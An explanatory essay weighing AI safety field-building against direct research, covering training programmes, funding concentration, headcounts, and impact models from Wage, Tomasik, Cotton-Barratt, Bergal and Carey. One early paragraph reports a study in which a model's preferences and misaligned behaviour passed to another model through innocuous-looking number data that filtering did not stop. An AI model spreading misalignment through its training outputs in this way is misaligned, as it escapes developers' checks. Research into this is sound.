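# Field-building or direct research: where an extra hour of AI safety effort does most

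## What field-building and direct research are

AI safety is work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The dangers include AI systems escaping human control and people using AI to do harm on a very large scale. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, counts both technical research on AI systems and non-technical work, such as drafting policy, as AI safety. A person who wants to help can do this work or bring other people to it. People in the field have long argued about which does more good, and the question is a practical one now that a single funder spends more than a hundred million dollars a year on recruiting and training people.

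Direct research is AI safety research that a person does herself, while the wider term "direct work" also includes policy. One example is a project on "subliminal learning" from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers had a language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developers intended, passed between models in the same way. Filtering the data did not prevent this, but it happened only when both models started from the same base model. Since developers often train new models on the output of older ones, a fault could spread through data that looks harmless.

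Field-building is work that brings people into AI safety, trains them or gives them places to work. Funders also call it capacity-building, and older texts use the term "meta" work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) distinguishes it from operations, which covers managing contracts, paying salaries and keeping an organisation running. Field-builders decide what kinds of people the field will need and where they could go, so they need to know a good deal about who is doing what. Zurek counts advising donors as field-building, and 80,000 Hours also includes grantmaking.

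Research and field-building overlap. Fellows in a training programme ran the owl experiment, so the project was research for them and field-building for the staff who selected and supported them. A professor who supervises doctoral students also does both.

### The main programmes

Roman's *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* (2026) describes the steps a newcomer takes, from first hearing about AI safety, through caring enough to consider working on it, to acquiring skills and choosing a job. Some kind of programme exists for every step.

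Many people start in a university group, such as Harvard's well-known AI Safety Student Team, where students meet to read and argue about AI risk. In 2026, Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the field's largest funder, published a set of career histories, including that of Adam, a student who joined the Harvard team's reading group and made most of his close friends there. At one of the team's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He then took a research fellowship at Redwood, interrupted his degree and stayed on. Groups like this depend heavily on whoever runs them and can easily fall apart when a strong organiser graduates. Kairos, founded in 2024, gives organisers money and mentors through its Pathfinder programme, which has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100 (Kairos, 2026).

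People without a group nearby can take online courses. BlueDot Impact has run courses on AI safety since 2021 and helps its students look for jobs in the field. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven, plus the facilitators who lead course discussions.

80,000 Hours is the standard example of career advice. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and offers individual conversations. One of its advisers might talk to a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer in one day. Conferences do something similar for people who are already curious. The Curve, for example, gathers people with different backgrounds and opinions to discuss contentious questions about the future of AI.

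The mentored research fellowship comes closest to an apprenticeship. MATS, one of the best known, places each fellow with an experienced researcher from an AI company, a research institute or a government body for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. In the summer 2026 round, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and help from a research manager. MATS says 446 fellows took part in four years, about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or company. These self-reported figures do not show how many of the 446 were already on their way into the field.

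Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that provides shared office space for several AI safety organisations and some individual researchers, on the theory that people who work near each other trade ideas and job offers. It also runs a fellowship, which its *Astra Fellowship* page describes as a fully funded, five-month, in-person programme with a mentor.

### Who pays

Outside AI companies and governments, which employ their own safety researchers, most of the money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly directs the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best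 guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The next largest donor on the digest's 2025 list, Longview Philanthropy, moved $60 million.

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the funding in the bulletin's 2025 column, which fits Zurek's guess of well over half. That share may shrink in 2026, when the bulletin forecasts about $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave the field nothing in 2025.

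Coefficient Giving funds field-building through a separate capacity-building team. Bergal, who works on the team, says that it gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity. The team covers global catastrophic risks in general but now works mostly on AI. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours, The Curve and many university groups, which together cover every kind of programme described above. In the second half of 2026, Kairos announced a further $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building so far.

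This concentration of funding also affects the evidence. Much of the evidence on field-building's results comes from the programmes themselves or from the funder that chose them. They have better data than an outsider could get, but they also have reasons to interpret it favourably.

### How large the field is

80,000 Hours estimated that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most careful recent count, gives a total of about 1,100 full-time workers (600 technical and 500 non-technical), up from 400 in his 2022 count (300 technical and 100 non-technical).

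McAleese listed organisations, estimated the full-time staff of each and added up the results. This method misses people who do safety research at places that do not call themselves AI safety organisations, which is common in universities. The estimates for listed organisations can also be wrong. He put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 people, but a member of the centre replied that it had about 18 on the technical side alone. The count can also be too high when it includes a broad institute on technology and ethics whose staff mostly study something else. The fivefold rise in non-technical workers since 2022 may be partly due to a longer list. The curve that McAleese fitted to his technical numbers shows slower growth of 21% a year, which doubles the workforce in a little under four years.

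Apparently nobody has counted as carefully since. Zurek went through the available documents in April 2026 and said somebody ought to publish a reasonably reliable headcount for the year. Kairos and Constellation (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, give rougher figures of "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in generalist roles, by which they mean field-builders, programme managers, operators and heads of organisations. They do not explain how they got the numbers.

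The total depends on who counts as a safety worker, as figures for the AI companies suggest. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column of March 2026, reports a count by Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people in safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's lists have about 105 people at the first three companies and nobody at xAI. Glass.ai's broad definition covers temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward and staff who try to keep chatbots from feeding a user's psychosis. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called its estimates too low, though none offered a better one. For 2026, the evidence supports only a rough range, from somewhat over 1,000 people to a few thousand.

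The number of trainees each year is large compared with any figure in that range. Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and other fellowships to take about 300. The estimate relies on extrapolation from data that end in late 2024, and some people do several fellowships in a row. If it is even roughly right, the research programmes will train more people in one year than McAleese found working in the whole field the year before.

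### Counterfactual and marginal impact

Numbers like these measure how much activity there is, but someone choosing between two ways to spend a year needs to know what difference their own work would make. Two distinctions from economics help with that.

The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a man drives his neighbour to the airport for her holiday. His counterfactual impact includes the holiday if she would otherwise have missed her flight, but only the train fare she saved if she would otherwise have caught a train that was running on time.

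BlueDot shows how much the distinction can matter. Nearly 1,000 of the people it has reached now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of them about 10% more likely to enter the field. On that assumption, some 910 would have entered anyway, and the courses account for the other 90, which the guide rounds to "nearly 100". The 10% is an illustration that nobody has measured. At 1%, the courses would account for about 10 careers, and at 50%, for over 300.

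Direct research needs the same correction. When a research institute hires someone, her counterfactual contribution is the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done in the post, plus any good or bad effects elsewhere of the runner-up not getting it. 80,000 Hours thinks this difference is often large in AI safety, because few applicants have what employers are looking for and those who do tend to get several offers.

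Marginal impact is what the next unit of effort adds, while average impact is the total result divided by the total effort. A restaurant kitchen with six cooks makes 120 meals an evening, an average of 20 per cook. The owner hires a seventh cook, but all the stoves are taken, so the new cook chops vegetables and the kitchen makes 125 meals. The average is still about 18 meals per cook, so an owner who looked only at the average would keep hiring, even though the seventh cook added only 5.

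BlueDot's 90 or so careers average about 13 for each of its seven staff over five years, which is impressive if the 10% holds. An eighth employee could add much less than that average or, if the seven are overstretched, more. The same distinction between average and marginal value applies to research. Kairos and Constellation believe that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top tenth of research talent. Someone could accept this claim about the next researcher and still hold that research is the most valuable thing the field has produced.

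Both distinctions apply to money as much as to time, so a donor with a spare million faces much the same choice as a graduate with a spare year. The graduate also has personal considerations. According to 80,000 Hours, technical jobs pay more at the median, and people find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than to move back. These facts may affect which path she prefers, but they matter to the comparison of impact only to the extent that they change what she can do later.

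The dispute is about people who could do either field-building or direct research well. Many good researchers would make poor organisers, and it is at least as common for good organisers to make poor researchers. Bergal believes that many of the people research and policy organisations are now hiring could found a leading field-building organisation or help set its strategy in the early days. When she put this to Shlegeris, he said he did not know how many of them have that ability, but he thought that those who do should strongly consider using it.

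A person able to do either could spend a year doing AI safety research or recruiting and training others who may do it. Which choice would lead to more good AI safety research, counting everything that follows from the year and subtracting what would have happened without that person?

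## The argument that recruiting a researcher beats being one

A person who spends a year on safety research adds one year of research to the field. If she instead spends that year persuading an equally able friend to enter the field, and he stays for thirty years, she adds thirty years of research, minus whatever he would have done without her. Most of the case for field-building is some version of this calculation. The argument comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Its members were already debating the argument when only a handful of people worked on AI safety.

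### Wage's two worlds

Later writers argue with the version in Matt Wage's *The haste consideration* (2012), a short post on the 80,000 Hours blog. Wage asks readers how long they would need, if they put all their effort into it, to convince one person who is at least as effective as they are at improving the world. He thinks most people could do it in under two years if they were strategic, but he gives no data for this estimate.

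He then compares two worlds. In one, you do nothing altruistic for two years and spend the rest of your life improving the world as much as you can. In the other, you spend the two years recruiting, convince one person, and never do anything altruistic again. Your recruit would have done nothing altruistic without you, and from then on does at least as much good as you would have done.

Either way, one capable person starts work at the end of the second year and continues for life. The outcome with the recruit is therefore at least as good as if you had done the work yourself, so two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as all the work you would have done in the years that followed.

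Many people object that you might have recruited ten others yourself, which would make the world where you do the work the better one. Wage replies that the recruit is, by assumption, at least as good as you at improving the world. That assumption makes the conclusion true by definition, because if you would have recruited ten people, the recruit will do something at least as valuable.

The reply is correct, but it makes the recruit much harder to find, because he has to match you at research, at persuading others and at sticking with it for decades. A brilliant researcher who never recruits anyone may not qualify. The logic holds, so any error would be in the estimate of two years, which looks less generous once the recruit has to be your equal in all three respects.

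Wage concludes that recruiting is valuable enough that anyone doing something else for altruistic reasons should ask whether it beats recruiting. He also concludes that time now is worth more than time later, because if the next two years can be worth as much as the rest of your life, they are worth more than any two-year stretch within it. The name "haste consideration" comes from this second conclusion. Wage applies it to careers, arguing that a job has a major drawback if it first requires several years of study in which you do nothing altruistic.

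If recruiting does more good than direct work, each recruit should also recruit, and so should everyone they bring in, which sounds like a pyramid scheme. The philosopher Toby Ord addressed this objection in a comment on the original post, which Brian Tomasik quotes in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*. In a pyramid scheme, people take money from those below them, and the scheme fails because the population is finite, but recruits to a cause don't pay anyone. Ord compares them to the early staff of Google, whose founders were right to spend some of their time hiring programmers, and then hiring people to do the hiring, instead of writing code. But he also thought that people who only recruited others to recruit would not produce much lasting growth. He guessed that perhaps half of an organisation's time should go to direct work, partly because that makes the organisation more convincing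 to newcomers.

### A rate of return that cannot last

Tomasik restates Wage's argument as a rate of return. If you need N years to create another person like yourself, the annual return r on your effort satisfies

(1 + r)^N = 2

If the number of altruists doubles every two years, as in Wage's example, the annual growth rate r is about 41%. One altruist becomes two after two years, 32 after ten and 1,024 after twenty. At the roughly 7% a year that Tomasik uses for comparison, an investment in the stock market would take about ten years to double.

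Tomasik thinks this is far too optimistic because this kind of growth levels off. In his example, a quantity grows over successive periods from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for another fifteen periods. Someone who saw only the first few periods would think it was doubling every period. The total over all 23 periods is 884. Starting one period ahead, at 2, and staying at 50 for one period longer raises the total to 933, a gain of only 5.5%, because a head start mostly makes the same growth happen slightly sooner.

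Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) gives a general rule for this situation. If recruiting moves the whole growth curve forward in time without changing where it ends, then

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

Tomasik's example fits the rule: the quantity started at 1, ended at 50 and gained one period, and the benefit was 49.

Cotton-Barratt applies the rule to a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it a day ahead of schedule. That is worth one day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, or about 250 years of one person's work, so each recruit is worth about 25 years. Each would be worth only 2.5 years if the movement levels off at 20,000, and 2,500 years if it reaches 10 million. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from the movement's eventual size, which nobody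 knows while it is still growing.

Cotton-Barratt concludes that growth matters a great deal for a young movement, and that direct work is usually better in a mature one. In a foreword added in 2017, he says he left out an important drawback of growth, which is that larger movements spend a larger share of their effort on communication and coordination. Doubling a movement's size may therefore add much less than double the value. The best community for some problems may be fairly small, with as many as possible of the people best placed to contribute and few others.

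A movement may not even stay at a plateau permanently. Tomasik points out that most social movements of the past no longer exist. Some won, as the movement to abolish slavery did in developed countries. Others lost their influence or, like Occupy Wall Street, held the public's attention only briefly. Recruiting early may do little more than make a movement peak sooner.

Tomasik also applies the argument to the past. If an activist movement in the 1970s was growing by 50% a year, the logic of haste implies that a year of one person's work in 1975 was worth 58 times as much as a year's work in 1985, and about 190,000 times as much as a year's work in 2005. He finds this very hard to believe. Someone like the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal-rights movement in the West, might come close, but Tomasik presumes the movement would have emerged without him, perhaps slightly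 smaller or a few years later.

These objections count against compounding, the idea that recruits bring in others, who then do the same. They count much less against the modest claim that it is worth spending a year to recruit one good researcher who will work in the field for thirty years and would not have joined otherwise.

Tomasik also makes an exception that is important for AI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, might permanently set the world's values when it arrives. What people do before then would matter enormously, because little they do afterwards could change those values. Starting a movement a year earlier makes little difference if its growth has levelled off by the time AGI arrives, but if it is still growing steeply, the extra year means it has more people at that point.

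The AI safety field seems to still be growing. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to his count of technical researchers. At that rate, a field that was one year ahead would be 21% larger when AGI arrived. A field of 600 researchers would add about 126 people a year, so one extra recruit advances it by only roughly three days.

Tomasik's essay also gives reasons both to act early and to wait. People become less idealistic as they age and underestimate how much they will change, which is a reason to do good early but also to doubt that a recruit will stay for life. In favor of waiting, Tomasik says that after many years of study, his estimates of how much good something does still shift by factors of 1.5 to 100 and sometimes change sign. An altruist who waits may therefore learn something worth more than the growth she gave up, although Tomasik adds that people learn a lot of this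 by doing the work.

### Bergal's version of 2026

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) makes the argument without relying on compounding. You could spend a little time on direct work, or use the same time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of his life. Bergal calls this the "naive case" and says recruiting the friend almost doubles your lifetime impact.

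A factor of 2 sounds much smaller than Wage's claim mostly because the two use different denominators. If a researcher with 40 working years left spends one of them recruiting a friend, and each then does 39 years of research, they do 78 years in total. She would have done 40 without recruiting him, so her career as a whole produces 1.95 times as much. The recruiting year by itself produces 39 years of research in place of one, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding how to spend the next year.

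The same reasoning has a longer history with donations. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* compares giving 10% of your income to effective charities with also persuading a friend to do the same. Together, the two of you do about twice as much good. By 2014, Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to make this pledge, had reported that its members had given more than $6 to effective charities for every $1 it had spent on building its membership. The true return would exclude what members would have given without the pledge. It is still easier to check than the return on recruiting researchers, because a friend's dollar buys as much as yours, while a friend's year of research may be worth a tenth of yours or three times as much.

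Bergal says the naive case needs two premises, one about how good your own direct work would have been and the other about how feasible it is to convince people as talented as you. She spends most of her essay arguing that convincing them is feasible, using a survey of several hundred people in or near the field and the career histories mentioned earlier.

Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with the direct work a field-builder gives up, and that people could make a variety of plausible cases. When she joined the funder in 2021, she split her time evenly between grants for technical research and grants for field-building. She later moved to field-building full-time, partly because she thought that team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. This is one grantmaker's impression, and a comparison of grants is only a loose guide to how one person should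 spend a year. She also says that opportunities in technical research look significantly better now than they did in 2021, so the gap she saw may have narrowed.

Shlegeris, whom she interviewed for the essay, has a useful perspective because he runs a research organisation, Redwood Research. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which had worked better, but thought MATS was at the very least competitive, and said that any rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly. His comparison supports founding a programme that became one of the field's largest, but it is weaker evidence for joining such a programme as its fiftieth employee.

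### The multiplier as a formula

Bergal's premises can be split into quantities that could be estimated separately. If a researcher spends s years recruiting, and we measure everything in years of her own research, she gives up s units.

During that time n people enter the field. Each needs d years, counted from the start of the recruiting, before doing any useful research, and research by humans matters for T years in total. Each recruit therefore contributes T − d years. Only a share c of the recruits would have stayed out of the field without her, and a year of a recruit's work is worth q of hers. The research she causes is n × c × q × (T − d). Dividing by what she gave up gives

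multiplier = n × c × q × (T − d) / s

A result above 1 means recruiting produced more research than she would have done herself. In Wage's story there is one recruit, he would not have come anyway, and he is her equal, so n, c and q are all 1. She spends two years recruiting him, and then he starts work. If he works for forty years, the multiplier is 40 / 2, or 20.

In a less favorable example, someone spends one year recruiting, with ten years left in which research matters. The figures are invented.

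| Assumption added | Value | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Three people join, all her equals and productive at once, and none would have come anyway | n = 3 | 30 |
| Seven in ten would have come anyway | c = 0.3 | 9 |
| Their work is worth half as much as hers | q = 0.5 | 4.5 |
| They need three years before doing useful work | d = 3 | 3.15 |

Even with the original 30 cut by nearly nine-tenths, recruiting still produces about three times as much research as she would do herself. The argument is strongest here. If each recruit has seven useful years ahead, she breaks even when a year of recruiting gives her a one-in-seven chance of bringing in one researcher as good as she is who would otherwise have stayed away. If her recruits are only half as good, she needs a two-in-seven chance.

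Anyone applying the formula knows only some of its terms. The recruiter knows s because it is her own time. She can count n, and programmes publish it, but a new employee should care about how many more people join because of her, which is harder to observe than the programme's total. The delay d is partly known. Bergal says the time between getting engaged and doing useful work is often under a year, even for some university students. Shortening the delay from three years to one raises the multiplier in the example from 3.15 to 4.05.

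The remaining terms are mostly guesses. Knowing c would require observing what the recruits would have done without the programme. Knowing q would require researchers to agree on what good research is worth, and they often disagree. T depends on forecasts of AI progress, and a small enough T takes the multiplier below 1. Suppose c could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and q anywhere from 0.25 to 1, with the other terms as in the table. The multiplier then runs from about 0.5, which favours doing research, to 10.5, which favours recruiting. Two people can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they find different values convincing.

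If BlueDot's courses made people 10% more likely to enter the field, as 80,000 Hours supposes, they account for nearly 100 careers. That took seven employees five years, or 35 years of staff time, so each staff year brought in about 2.8 people who would not have entered otherwise. If the recruits are half as good as the staff would have been, the delay is three years and T is ten, the formula gives a multiplier of about 10. If the courses made people only 1% more likely to enter, the multiplier is about 1.

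80,000 Hours thinks each BlueDot employee has probably contributed more by recruiting others than they would have in a role without a multiplier. The calculation supports this as long as the true effect is well above 1%, but it is rough. It omits future alumni, alumni who will later leave, and the work of the facilitators who lead the discussions, and it treats every full-time role in AI safety as research.

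Multiplying averages can mislead even when each average is right. Suppose a programme has three recruits. One is as good as the recruiter but would have come anyway, while the other two came because of her and are each a quarter as good as she is. The recruits are on average half as good as the recruiter, and two-thirds came because of her, so the formula gives 3 × 2/3 × 1/2, or the equivalent of one colleague as good as she is. In fact she added two people at a quarter each, or half a colleague. The formula would instead underestimate her contribution if only the excellent recruit had needed persuading. To estimate its multiplier, a programme therefore needs to know whether its best recruits would have come anyway, not just what percentage of all its recruits would have.

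The value of q also depends on who is recruiting, since it compares the recruits with the recruiter. A student of average research ability may well recruit people better than herself, which would put q above 1. 80,000 Hours argues that talent is "heavy-tailed", with the best people far more productive than most of their peers. If so, one exceptional recruit could be worth more than the student's entire career, but nearly everyone an exceptional researcher could recruit would be less productive than she is.

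The formula omits recruits who go on to recruit others, which would raise the multiplier. It also assumes that nobody else would have done the recruiter's research. If she turns down a research job and the runner-up does it 60% as well, the world loses only 0.4 of a year of research, and the multiplier in the example rises from 3.15 to almost 8. The recruits' jobs need the same correction, though, since each recruit may take a post that another good applicant would have filled. Finally, c reflects whether someone joins the field but not when. Recruiting someone who would have arrived two years later without help adds two years of research, however long he stays. A recruiter who only speeds people up should replace T − d with the length of the head start, which can greatly reduce her result.

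Finally, q can be negative. Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make things worse. She thinks the benefits so far have substantially outweighed these harms. If she is right, the harms lower the average multiplier but leave it positive, though a particular programme run with poor judgement could have a negative one.

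### Carey's reasons for giving up on haste

Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* (2021) that nobody in effective altruism seemed to believe the argument any more. Carey gives three reasons.

Growth levels off, as Tomasik expected. According to Carey, the effective altruism movement grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 and by only about 10% a year between 2018 and 2020. Once the ideas have reached most of the people likely to accept them, earlier outreach has only brought the movement to its full size sooner. Carey says he saw similar patterns in AI safety.

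AI safety does not seem to have levelled off since. McAleese's 21% is twice the rate Carey gives for effective altruism, and the number of people who want to join may be growing faster still. *AI safety undervalues founders*, whose author declares a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, says that applications to be a MATS fellow are growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold. Applicants are not yet researchers, and many of them apply to several programmes. Still, these figures are consistent with a field that is some way from running out of interested people. But if so many people are already applying, more of them might have entered the field without a recruiter's help, which would weaken the case for recruiting.

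Carey's next reason is that a recruiter's own returns fall over time, because the easiest recruits come first. Your best friends are much easier to recruit than your other friends, and friends of friends are harder still. Recruiting also gets harder after you leave university. The people who did the most good with Carey or because of him included a couple of his best friends from high school and some friends from his local LessWrong group, a meetup for readers of an online forum about reasoning and AI. He thinks recruiting them may have mattered much more than anything he did directly. His later attempts at persuasion made some difference, but less than his direct work.

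In the formula, this means that n does not rise in proportion to s. Suppose the recruiter in the table's example brings in three people in her first year, one in her second and, on average, half a person in her third. If the other terms stay the same, those years have multipliers of 3.15, 1.05 and about 0.5. The average over the three years is about 1.6, which looks like a success, even though she would have done better to return to research after the second year. A programme that reaches strangers through courses or advertising need not be limited to one person's friends, but it will presumably also reach the most receptive people first.

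Carey has therefore sometimes told university students not to spend too much time on recruiting, especially the top students who might become distinguished academics or policymakers and could use the time to prepare. He thinks, very roughly, that the best amount is one month of full-time work for some people and one year for others. This is far from Wage's position, but it keeps the part of the argument that is easiest to defend, which is that talking to your most capable friends takes little time and may be the best thing you ever do. Bergal quotes a compatible view from Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, that people who do direct work should spend a larger share of their time helping with field-building.

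The last reason is that recruits' views harden. Carey says that effective altruism presented itself as a question, not a fixed doctrine, but that its members' habits and attitudes hardened "severely". When leaders later changed their minds about what mattered most, members complained that the new message did not represent them. A recruiter who changes her mind may therefore find that her recruits do not follow. This contradicts one of the main arguments for growing the movement. 80,000 Hours, in *Building effective altruism*, recommends growth to people unsure which problem is most pressing, arguing that members will switch to better problems as these are found.

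A commenter, AGB, replied that Carey had this backwards, and that the chance of changing your mind is a reason to recruit. In AGB's example, someone in 2015 can work for a year on a cause P, or spend the year recruiting and gain two years of work from people of her own ability. She chooses to recruit. By 2020 she has moved to a cause Q, which she now considers ten times as valuable as P, but only a quarter of her recruits have come with her. Their six months of work on Q are worth five years on P, so recruiting beat direct work by a factor of five, rather than the factor of two she had expected. AGB doesn't count the recruits who stayed with P, whose year and a half of work would raise the total to 6.5 years.

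Carey called this a good point, said it had changed his thinking a lot, and added a note to his post saying that fixed views do not in themselves count against the haste consideration. He was not fully persuaded. He thinks that, by default, a recruit will do whatever the recruiter valued when she recruited him. In practice, recruits' views improve only a little over the years, so recruiting brings less of an added benefit than some people had hoped. Recruiting also fixes the recruiter's own ideas and takes time she could have used to question them. He concluded that, on balance, recruiting is "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty".

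Even if Carey's doubts about the recruits are right and none of them ever moves to Q, the recruiter in AGB's example still gets two years of work on P in return for one. A more serious problem could be that recruiting delays her own discovery of Q. In the example, recruiting gains her the equivalent of four more years on P than direct work would have, but each year of delay loses her nine, because she spends that year on P instead of on Q, which is ten times as valuable. If the delay is longer than about five months, the loss outweighs the gain from recruiting's fivefold return.

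## The worry that recruiting becomes an end in itself

The multiplier argument depends on recruits eventually doing research. If most of them recruit other people instead, or never find a research job, a field can grow for years but produce little research. Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, named this worry. Peter Wildeford, then known as Peter Hurford, was writing about effective altruism (EA) as a whole, and by "meta" he meant getting more people to work on a cause instead of working on it yourself. He accepted the argument for recruiting, donated to organisations that did it, and did not think the movement was in the trap yet. But he feared that it might become, in words he took from the journalist Dylan Matthews, "really good at expanding itself but not necessarily good at actually helping people".

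### Five steps from the payoff

Wildeford describes a plan that he says sounds a bit silly, though he had funded a form of it. A donor pays someone to find volunteer mentors, who advise new effective altruism chapters at universities. The chapters attract students, who then graduate, take jobs and donate to charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

In a 2016 follow-up, Rohin Shah, who ran a local group and helped coordinate others, called a series like this a "chain of impact". Any step can fail. The staff member may be bad at finding mentors, or the mentors may do no better than the staff member would have by advising chapters directly. Some chapters will never get going, for reasons no mentor could fix, and others will run well but produce few donors.

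If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The final payoff therefore has to be about six times that of a direct donation for the plan to do as well on average. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the payoff only needs to be 1.7 times as large.

A sixfold payoff is not absurd, since one good chapter might produce dozens of donors. A donor who cares only about the average result has no further reason to avoid long chains once she has multiplied the probabilities. Wildeford worries partly that people forget to multiply. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described a former student activist named Linda. Most subjects thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every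 feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who hears a detailed plan can make the same mistake and find the plan more plausible with each added step.

Shah replied that a recruiting organisation usually helps many groups at once, so it would be very surprising if none of them achieved anything. Suppose ten chapters share the first two steps, while the other three steps succeed or fail separately for each chapter. The chance that at least one chapter achieves something is 48%, compared with 17% for a single chapter. But the expected number of successful chapters is still 17% of ten, or 1.7. Helping many groups makes it less likely that the donor gets nothing, but it doesn't make a plan worthwhile if its average return is too low.

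Shah was more worried about errors that build up along the chain. If five organisations in a row each overestimate their results by 20%, the one at the top overestimates its final impact by a factor of about 2.5. People who start recruiting organisations probably already thought recruiting was worthwhile, so there may be some bias at every level. An organisation can avoid most of this by reporting only its effect on the next step, but someone still has to estimate the rest of the chain before a donor can compare the organisation's work with direct work.

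Organisations may also pursue whatever they measure. Shah imagined a team that supports local groups and judges itself by the number of large groups. The groups could respond by holding big speaker events and counting vaguely interested students as members. If the groups judge themselves by pledges to donate, they could attract students with free food and then put social pressure on them to sign. Shah did not think all of this was happening, but he worried that pledges from local groups were worth less than the average pledge.

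Later data on pledges gives some support to this worry. Giving What We Can found that only about 30% of the people who pledged 10% of their income were recording donations with it five years after they signed. Reporting is voluntary, but according to its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation*, surveys of pledgers who record nothing gave no clear sign that most of them still donate. The organisation estimates that an average pledger will donate $100,000 before retiring. It credits itself with about $15,000 of this, after discounting for donations that arrive late, go to less effective charities or would have happened anyway. A local group that counts signatures doesn't measure how much people later donate or how much of that the pledge caused.

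### Club Club

At college, Wildeford used to joke about a "Club Club", whose meetings would all be about how to advertise itself, recruit members and keep them. One commenter replied that a friend had founded a very similar club in high school. This "Sandwich Club" existed to have as many members as possible, never met, and lasted two years.

The chapter plan turns into Club Club if the chapters tell students that the best thing they can do is build chapters rather than donate. Every step of the plan can then succeed without any money reaching a charity.

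Shah was not worried that recruiting would become an end in itself. A recruiting organisation may help another organisation that also supports others, but the chain eventually reaches one that does direct work. This would fail only if an organisation in the chain changed direction drastically. He expected that the final impact might be much smaller than people hoped, but not that it would vanish. His argument is convincing for organisations with a fixed purpose, such as a fundraiser for malaria nets, but less so for a student group, which can drift from asking people to donate to asking them to help it grow, without anyone deciding that it should.

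A commenter on Wildeford's post thought donors would prevent the problem. Charity Science, a fundraising group, appealed to donors because it could show that it moved money to good charities, and it would lose that appeal if it stopped moving money to them. Another commenter replied that Charity Science had designed its fundraising experiments to produce clear results, which most recruiting lacks. The first commenter conceded that the argument applied only to donors who insist on such evidence. In AI safety, one funder supplies most of the philanthropic money, so this safeguard depends heavily on how much evidence a single team of grantmakers demands.

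A group can also end up recruiting because it is the easiest thing for beginners to do. Another commenter said Harvard's effective altruism group had sometimes struggled to find things to do besides talks and outreach events.

Wildeford adds that supporting recruitment can be a way to avoid deciding which cause matters most. Someone unsure whether to help animals or people in poverty can fund the movement as a whole and feel good about it without working out the answer. But judging a recruiter's results eventually requires an answer, because the value of a recruit depends on what he goes on to do.

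He also worries about when the recruiting will stop. A saying often attributed to Abraham Lincoln recommends spending four of the six hours you have for chopping down a tree on sharpening the axe. A movement doesn't know how much time it has and may still be recruiting when that time runs out. Stefan Schubert, a philosopher, replied to the post that recruiting obviously has to stop at some point, and that the useful question is how to divide effort now. Jeff Kaufman, whom Wildeford quotes, doubts that people can build a giant movement optimised for growth and then turn it into one optimised for helping. If he is right, a movement needs to do some direct work all along, even while recruiting has the higher return.

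Wildeford also says that good direct work may attract more people than outreach does. This is an argument about how to recruit, and others defend it too.

### How much recruiting is too much

As remedies, Wildeford suggested that people be more sceptical of a plan the more steps separate it from its impact, and that more of them have a substantial stake in direct work. He aimed to split his own donations evenly between recruiting and direct work, as Kaufman also tried to do, and hoped this would set an example for the movement.

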